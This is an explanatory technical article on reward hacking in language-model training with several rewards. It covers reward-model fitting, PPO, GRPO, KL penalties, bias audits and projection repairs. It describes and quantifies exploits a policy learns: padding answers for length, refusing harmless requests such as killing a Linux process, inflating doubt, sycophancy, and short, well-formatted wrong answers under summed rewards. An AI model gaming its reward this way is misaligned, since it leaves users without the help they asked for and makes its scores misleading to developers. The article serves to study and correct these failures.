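# Reward hacking when a language model is trained on several rewards: padded answers, excessive hedging, and the standard fixes

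## How a model is trained against separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without improving what its designers meant it to measure. It is a persistent problem in training language models because nobody has a direct measure of a good answer. Developers want answers that help the user, cause no harm and are true, so they train models on numerical scores that approximate those qualities. A model can raise these scores by answering better, but also by writing more than the question needs, refusing harmless requests, or expressing doubt about things it reliably gets right.

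A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous corpus, then learns from example conversations to answer questions. The next stage is usually some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring model, called the reward model, to the comparisons. The language model then answers many prompts and shifts towards answers that score well. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Lambert (2025) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the finished model serves its users.

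### Why the scores are separate

The separation can be traced to an early system at Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on a mixture could handle both, and Anthropic used its single score to train the assistant.

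Meta kept the scores separate for longer. In *Llama 2* (2023), it trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta reasoned that a single model would have to distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better answer. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on the safety comparisons, where the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. During training, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) still used two reward models, one trained on 66,000 comparison pairs for helpfulness and the other on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. Many developers instead combine their scores into one number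 with a weighted sum. Researchers call this scalarisation, and it has its own failure modes.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of replies twice, once for each criterion. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", the more complete and better organised reply ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. If the annotators had answered only "which is better?", the data would show their overall preference but not the trade-off behind it. The conflict also appears in reward models. Among the ten strongest in the benchmark *RMB* (2024), those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. *RMB* attributes this partly to style, since helpfulness favours detailed answers and harmlessness favours refusals.

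Honesty fits this scheme badly. Bai and colleagues largely left it to other techniques, and one of their test pairs suggests why. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologises and admits to not knowing, while the other is a fluent account of the Electoral College with errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Their reward model strongly favoured the fluent reply. In its three most confident mistakes on that test, it ranked a polished, misleading reply above an admission of ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the fluent reply, and the reward model had been trained only on model-written text, so the example may overstate the problem.

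Overconfidence and excessive hedging (qualifying an answer with too many caveats, disclaimers or expressions of doubt) are opposite failures, and different rewards produce them. A reward fitted to what people like usually penalizes hedging. Excessive hedging mostly comes from the rewards that developers add to discourage harm and falsehood, such as safety scores, deductions for false statements and credit for declining to answer. When a model hedges too much, the general preference data is therefore probably not the cause. Honesty rewards also tend to rely on some kind of check, for instance against a reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, contrast learned reward models with such rule-based checkers, which give clear results but need questions with known answers.

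### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Its training data hold no numbers, only pairs in which one answer beat the other. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. To fit the model, developers adjust its weights to minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all the pairs. This pushes up the score of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

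The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.1 means little without the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Each comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Suppose raters shown two equally good answers pick the longer one 55 times in 100. The best fit then gives the longer answer a reward higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2, and that 0.2 counts the same as a real difference in quality.

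Reward models also match human preferences only roughly. Meta's helpfulness model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they had marked one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they found nearly equal. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that an older open reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of that mismatch is noise in the human choices, and reward models also have measurable biases towards particular traits.

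### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers can do this when the language model is in use, or they can fine-tune it on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four rounds of Llama 2's RLHF. Even this mild method magnifies a small bias in the reward model. If one answer in five has a trait that earns a bonus, and the answers are otherwise equal, the winner of 16 samples has the trait 97% of the time.

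Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy using the answers it writes. The reward model scores each answer, and another network, the value model, estimates the score to expect. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above the estimate and less likely if it scores below. The difference between the score and the estimate is called the advantage. PPO also clips each update to remove the incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio at once.

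Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek used groups of 16 for its R1 models, but a group of four is enough to show the arithmetic. If the answers score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the last earned its extra 0.2 by being padded, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087. The padded answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the last answer were instead excellent and scored 3.0, its advantage would still be +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so on prompts where all the answers are about equally good, a trivial bonus for padding produces as large an update as a real improvement would elsewhere.

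### The KL penalty and where it leads

Left alone, any of these optimisers will follow the reward model into its mistakes. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use one as of 2026. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the policy's own answers y, where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. Training then maximises

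average reward − β × KL divergence

and the strength β sets the price of moving. Meta's team set β to 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, partly to reduce reward hacking. Anthropic's coefficient in 2022 was 0.001. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might have been unnecessary at that strength, since the divergence typically stayed under 100 and the total cost therefore under 0.1.

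This objective has an exact solution, and most of the arithmetic of reward hacking follows from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Fix a prompt and require the probabilities to sum to one, with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) leaves log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, or in other words

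π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the starting model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the answer stays at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model can produce.

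The raters who chose the longer answer 55 times in 100 taught the reward model to add 0.2 for length. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one that is otherwise the same by exp(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4. If 20% of the starting model's answers were long, the odds go from 1:4 to about 1.85:1, and the share rises to 65%. A slight preference among raters becomes the model's usual behavior, and the calculation is the same whether or not the extra length helps the reader.

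In the same example, moving from 20% to 65% raises the average reward by 0.090 and the KL penalty by 0.047, for a net gain of 0.042. Going past 65% would raise the reward further, but the penalty would rise by more.

Real training runs seldom reach this optimum. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the multiplier would be e²⁰⁰, which is so large that the formula sets no practical limit and the outcome depends on how long training runs. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference point was not fixed. GRPO rescales the reward by dividing by the standard deviation, so a given β does not have the same effect as it does under PPO. The formula is most useful for showing the direction in which training pushes the model and how sharply that push depends on β.

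### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal version of the everyday definition at the start of this section. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward is what the designers care about. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0), but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between policies raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

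The second case is safe only because the robot has just a few fixed policies to choose from. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, and Skalse and colleagues proved that once all such random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. No practical reward model meets that standard. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not whether training will take it.

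*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different test, which counts training as reward hacking only when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. Many padded models would not count, because they answer better than they did before training, even though their answers are too long. The everyday definition includes these cases, and anyone tuning a reward wants to catch them. DeepSeek saw a plainer failure when it trained against its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The team ended up using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

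### Padding, needless refusal and inflated doubt

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A good reply is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Length padding adds words that raise the reward and leave the answer no better:

"Boiling an egg is a simple but rewarding skill! Egg size, altitude and personal taste all play a part. For a firm yolk, aim for about ten minutes. In summary, ten minutes will give you a firm yolk."

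Padding an answer raises its helpfulness score because raters have tended to reward detail. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place verbosity in the most common class of exploits, in which a model amplifies a surface trait because that is easier than producing a better answer.

A safety score pulls towards something else:

"Boiling water can cause severe burns, and undercooked eggs may carry salmonella. I'd recommend speaking to a qualified food-safety professional."

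The extreme case is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Lambert reprints a chat model's reply to a question about how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). The model declined to help harm processes "or any other living being". Bai and colleagues saw a milder form in their own early models, which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and it is much easier to learn than being useful. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since system prompts and the developers' data guidelines also affect how often a model refuses.

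Uncertainty inflation is the third exploit. The model states more doubt, or declines to answer more often, than its real error rate warrants:

"It may be somewhere between six and fifteen minutes, but I can't be certain, and sources differ."

A model that answers a question correctly every time has no reason to give a vague answer, unless its reward deducts points for false statements and few or none for vague ones.

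Each exploit gains on one score and usually loses on another, so it raises the training objective only if the gain exceeds the losses on the other scores plus the KL penalty. If the salmonella warning adds 0.3 to the safety score and takes 0.1 off the helpfulness score, and the two count equally, the net gain across the scores is 0.2. At β = 0.1, this again raises the odds of the warning by a factor of 7.4. At the optimum, an exploit is more common than the plain answer if its net gain exceeds β × ln(k), where the starting model's odds against the exploit were k to 1. With the same β, that threshold is 0.14 for a habit already present in one answer in five and 0.69 for one present in one answer in a thousand, so a net gain of 0.2 is enough only for the more common habit. The KL penalty is therefore most effective against strange behaviour, such as strings of gibberish that happen to score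 well, and least effective against wordiness, caveats and polite refusals, which most starting models already produce readily.

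## Testing what a reward model pays for before training on it

A policy trained on a biased reward model learns the bias, so it takes less work to find the bias before training starts. The test requires only the reward model and some prepared answers. A developer creates pairs of answers that differ in one trait but match in everything that should affect the score, especially correctness, and then compares their scores.

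### Building the pairs

Take the question "Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4. How many are left?" A pair for length could be:

"3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32. He has 32 left."

"Tom bought 3 boxes of 12 eggs, so he had 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. He broke 4, so he has 36 − 4 = 32 left."

A pair for hedging could be:

"The answer is 32."

"I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 32."

A single pair is weak evidence, so the developer uses several hundred and records how often the version with the trait scores higher, and by how much on average. If that version scores higher in 60% of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 pairs and a little over four with 500.

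The average score gap between direct and hedged answers also needs a point of comparison, because reward models use different scales. One is how much the score drops when a direct answer is wrong ("The answer is 40."). Suppose the average scores are 1.0 for a direct right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right one, 0.7 for a direct wrong one and 0.3 for a hedged wrong one. Hedging then lowers the score by 0.4 and being wrong lowers it by only 0.3, so a direct wrong answer scores higher than a hedged right one.

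Template sentences like these are exact but stilted. For more natural pairs, developers ask a language model to rewrite real answers, but the rewriting can also change the tone or fix small mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model add the trait to an answer, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compared the two rewritten versions. Both versions had been through the rewriter, so its side effects should largely cancel. They also showed people 100 pairs per trait, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a trait such as a numbered list, and a reward model's preference for it is not a flaw if people prefer it about as often.

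### Length bias now runs in both directions

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*, the most thorough recent audit of this kind. Four are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. Three of these are from the Skywork family and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

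To test for length bias, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one as often with the verbose version as with the original. The table gives these rates and the results of the hedging test described below.

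| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

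The DeBERTa model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems when the answers are of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that answer is padded, because it picks the longer text. The four newer models lose 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length, which seems to have created a bias against longer answers.

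The reward model is wrong to score a 477-word solution to a school problem below a wrong answer, though most readers would agree that such a long solution deserves a low score. Some of the drop may also be deserved, since a fairly small model wrote the verbose versions and could have muddled a few.

The direction of the length bias also depends on the prompts. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and correlated reward with length within each prompt. The correlation was slightly positive for all three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13), although the same models had given lower scores to verbose maths answers. Longer answers to open-ended questions may be better, so a correlation can't establish bias the way a controlled pair can. Still, a developer who tested only maths would conclude that these models penalise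 length, and might add a length bonus that other prompts don't need.

### Hedging costs points whether or not the answer is right

For a reward model that is competent at the task, Fein and colleagues set out an ideal ordering:

direct right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong

A reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one, however they are phrased. It should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong one. This was tested on four sets of questions covering school maths, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks, using the same "I'm not entirely sure" template as in the egg example.

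All five reward models got the last step backwards, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the school maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of pairs. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

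Reward models penalize hedging even when the answer is correct. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In that setup, Skywork-Llama-8B picked the correct answer only 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The penalty for hedging also barely depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly.

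In the example scores above, hedging lowers the reward by 0.4 whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model is trained on this reward with β = 0.1, the optimal policy divides the odds of a hedge by e⁴, or about 55, for right and wrong answers alike. A starting model that hedges 20% of its answers would end up hedging fewer than one in 200.

Older results from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are consistent with this. The paper tested the same DeBERTa reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. These openings were scored without an answer after them, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. In the human comparisons used to train the reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference.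 In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while the versions trained with human feedback used more confident ones.

Current models still look as if they were trained on rewards that favour confident answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. A preference-trained helpfulness reward therefore usually pushes a policy towards overconfidence, so excessive hedging must come from something else.

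### Raters and judges that might favour hedging

That conclusion would be wrong if enough raters, or the language models that now often stand in for them, liked hedged answers. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Adding a phrase expressing doubt to correct answers written by GPT-4 cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. Only GPT-4-turbo accepted more of the correct answers when they were hedged, 88.5% compared with 86.5%, and it also accepted slightly more wrong ones. Its acceptance rate for correct answers did not rise when they came from a second system, and it penalised hedging like the other models when it had to choose between two answers. Human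 judges given the same task were about as accurate with the added phrases (87.0%) as without them (87.3%), but they could check each answer against the reference. People choosing between two chat replies usually have no reference answer, which may be why expressing doubt counts against a reply in preference data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both reward models and language-model judges favoured vague answers over specific ones, and that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In one pair about exercise, the vague answer lists benefits for weight, general health and well-being, while the specific answer explains the effect on visceral fat and diabetes risk. The vague answer makes more claims, so the reward models may have been rewarding breadth. It also expresses no doubt. A policy trained on this reward could learn to sound certain while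 saying little that anyone can check, which is a different exploit from excessive hedging.

Rewarding hedges is most justified on legal questions, because a lawyer's "generally" is part of the claim and deleting it makes the answer less accurate, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" only describes the speaker. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of equally long legal answers, one of which kept words such as "likely" and "generally" while the other stated the same conclusions as certain. Six models scored the properly hedged answer higher in most pairs (57% to 77%), but the other two did so in only 40% and 21%. Reward models apparently have some ability to credit qualifications that are part of the claim, but not much. In the small training set, this category was among the three or four weakest legal ones for all eight models. In another set of pairs, where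 a disclaimer replaced the legal answer, all eight mostly scored the real answer higher (64% to 99%), so an ordinary preference reward evidently doesn't favor padding with disclaimers.

A judge's instructions can make it favour hedging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses language models to label preference data, includes an honesty rubric that groups correct, confident answers with answers that contain mistakes but flag them precisely. This is sensible if the judge can spot the mistakes, but a judge that can't will tend to reward answers simply for flagging mistakes.

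A model can similarly exploit rewards that check individual claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains image captioning by comparing captions claim by claim, and its training recipe needs a safeguard to keep the model from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. The safeguard multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond an allowed number, so five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%. Both examples involve rewards designed to promote honesty or accuracy.

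### Projecting a bias out of the score

After a test finds a bias, the developer can retrain the reward model on pairs that penalise the trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this and cut the model's disagreement with people over vagueness by 22.8 points, though disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Fein and colleagues used a repair that takes less compute and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. It relies on the final hidden state, h, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer, the reward head, computes the score.

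1. Run about 500 test pairs through the reward model and record h at the last token of each answer.
2. Average h over the hedged answers and over the direct ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging.
3. For each new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p: h′ = h − α(p·h)p. Setting α to 1 removes all of it.
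4. Pass h′ to the reward head as usual.

In a toy case, each hidden state has two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking hedging, and the reward is the first minus the second. The four answers from the egg example are then (1.0, 0), (1.0, 0.4), (0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0.4), with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 as before. The hedged average minus the direct average is (0, 0.4), so p is (0, 1). Projecting it out sets the second number to zero, and the rewards become 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. The hedged right answer now scores higher than the direct wrong one. Whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the hidden state, full projection makes the average reward gap exactly zero on the pairs used to find p, because their average difference lies entirely along p, though individual pairs can still differ in reward.

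On real reward models, the average accuracy lost to hedging fell from between 9 and 31 points to between −4 and 2. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 65.4% of the time where it could rank the plain answers correctly, and 33.7% of the time where it could not. The blanket penalty on hedging had therefore hidden, but not erased, some information about which questions the reward model could judge correctly. However, the reward now discourages hedging on easy questions only weakly, where before it was almost certain to do so. If a safety or factuality reward elsewhere in the mix favors caveats, this reward will do less to counteract it.

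For length, the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but the DeBERTa model's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as guessing. Skywork-Llama-8B's hardly changed. Fein and colleagues could also reduce a third bias, position bias, in which a correct option's score depends on where it appears in a list. The projection nearly removed position bias from the DeBERTa model on school maths but had little or no effect on some of the others.

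Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with either the length or the position repair, and did not change with the hedging repair. Fein and colleagues counted any loss under five points as acceptable, a generous threshold, since about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, the length repair raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

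Projecting at full strength can also remove too much. A further test labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label that scored best and how often the reward model was right. Full-strength projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preferences had been partly informative, and the projection removed that information.

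### Sycophancy and model style

The same loss of information explains why the method works poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models scored the answer that agreed with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement reduced this sycophancy in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. With the AllenAI model on school maths, agreement with correct users fell from 96% to 28%, while agreement with mistaken users rose from 76% to 89%.

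In the toy case, suppose the second number tracks agreement and adds to the reward, and the direction found for agreement is (0.6, 0.8), which points partly towards correctness. Projecting it out shrinks the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 0.30 to 0.05. In these models, the hidden states for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong are much alike. A simple classifier trained on them could barely separate the two cases, although it easily separated hedged from direct answers.

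The other resistant bias is towards the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one model compared with nine others, and correlated that with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers argue that no single direction captures such a style, but their evidence is weaker than for sycophancy, because removing one direction in their classifier test removed most of the style signal, much as it did for hedging.

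### HARVE and the choice of pairs

HARVE looks like a different repair, since it edits the reward head once instead of adjusting every hidden state. For a head that computes a weighted sum w·h, the two come to the same thing:

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The main differences are which pairs supply the directions and how strong the edit is. Liu, Bo and colleagues wrote 784 legal and compliance pairs with the help of two New York attorneys. Each pair has a sound answer and one with a planted flaw, such as an invented citation or a missing part of a legal test. Another 419 pairs came from an existing general-purpose benchmark. For each reward model, they took its three or four weakest legal categories. In each category, they kept only the training pairs in which the flawed answer had scored higher, typically about nine out of twenty, and averaged the shift in h from the sound answer to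 the flawed one. They then removed the space spanned by these average directions from w.

Keeping only the pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher guarantees that each direction points towards higher reward. The edit multiplies the flawed answers' average lead on those pairs by 1 − α, so α = 1 erases the lead and anything larger reverses it. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, all of which reverse the lead.

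GRM-Llama-3.2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, originally ranked the sound answer first in 46% of the targeted test pairs. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs mixed with general data raised that to 54%, while HARVE raised it to 83%. In the untargeted categories, five of the eight reward models improved by about one to four points and three lost up to two. Seven of the eight also improved on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, but this is not an independent check because the researchers had consulted RM-Bench when choosing α.

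A developer's choice of repair depends on what the test found. Fein and colleagues' templates isolate one known trait, so the developer knows what the repair removes. HARVE's directions cover whatever distinguishes the flawed answers that succeeded, including flaws nobody has named, but the developer knows less about what else was removed along with those flaws.

### What fixed answers leave out

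Every test so far uses answers written in advance, but training produces new answers and favours those that score well. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much policies pick up these biases during training, and Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy on their edited reward models. A fixed set of answers cannot rule out that a repaired model passes the original test but still has a related weakness that no test pair covered.

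A controlled pair measures how much a trait raises the reward, but not how often the policy will produce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied whether a policy trained with GRPO would exploit language-model judges that wrongly accept certain stock phrases as correct answers. In its set-up, a phrase that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of the time earns a reward about once per training step, or 300 times in a 300-step run. A policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge at roughly that exposure. The researchers did not think a judge worth training against if the expected exposure was below 0.17 rewarded answers per step.

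Padding and hedging can be checked the same way before training. A developer can sample a few hundred answers from the starting model, count how many are padded or hedged, and multiply each rate by the corresponding reward gap.

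## Combining several rewards into one score

Reward models can each pass every test in the previous section and still train a bad policy together, because the policy update depends only on their combined score. Developers usually combine the rewards in a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and fix the weights before training starts. The sum can also include penalties for needless refusal and scores for calibrated confidence, so its faults affect those terms too.

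### What a weighted sum hides

Suppose a maths answer earns one point for being correct, one for following a required format and one for staying within a length limit, written as [correctness, format, length]. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores [1, 0, 0], while a wrong, overlong answer in the right format scores [0, 1, 0]. With equal weights, both total 1. A short, well-formatted wrong answer scores [0, 1, 1] and totals 2, more than the correct one. The policy drifts towards whichever points are easiest to earn, and format and brevity are much easier to learn than mathematics.

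In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on this kind of reward, using GRPO with equal weights and 10,000 maths problems. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length scores must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Most of the model's answers became short, well formatted and wrong. Once correct answers were rare, many groups of sampled answers contained none for GRPO to reinforce.

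The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of competition problems. The last row uses the adaptive weights described below.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Equal weights make the mean of the three scores the training objective, and the model that lost 18 points of accuracy has the highest mean of the three models. The developers' choice of objective explains only part of this result, because training with fixed equal weights also failed to maximise that mean. Another weighting rule in the same comparison did better on all three scores, reaching 51.2 on accuracy, 95.6 on format and 95.5 on length.

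The damage also depends on the training method and the starting model. With PPO instead of GRPO, the same fixed weights left accuracy at 54.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.5 to 15.9 with GRPO and fixed weights.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

One possible remedy is to give accuracy more weight. Yuan and colleagues weighted accuracy at 1.5 and the other two rewards at 0.75 each, but accuracy ended at 45.9, still ten points below the untrained model. With those weights, an answer that earns only the accuracy reward scores 1.5, the same as an inaccurate answer that earns both of the others.

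GRPO can also cancel the weights, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is short, the short one gets the same advantage whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 1. The smaller weight has an effect only in groups where some answer is correct.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe this effect and prove a more general result. In their model, a policy can attempt the task, take a shortcut or do neither. The shortcut always earns the easy reward. Either choice earns both rewards with probability η, and an attempt that doesn't earn both still earns the hard reward with probability ρ. Under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and pays for a single success, the shortcut's expected lead is

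(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × the reward for one success

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the lead is 0.09, even though attempts succeed 91% of the time. In an averaged, noise-free version of GRPO, the policy ends up always taking the shortcut, even when it starts with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts.

The proof leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.09 would multiply the shortcut's odds by only e^0.9, or about 2.5. But a penalty as weak as DeepSeek's would hardly restrain the policy.

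In one experiment, Li and colleagues added a reward for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). When trained on correctness alone, Qwen3-4B averaged 310 tokens per answer and solved 63.4% of test problems at least once in four tries. With the two rewards weighted equally, it solved 22.0% and averaged nine tokens per answer, just enough to state a guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it solved 21.3%.

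In another experiment, a deliberately faulty reward gave points for negative final answers. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. Weights that are safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

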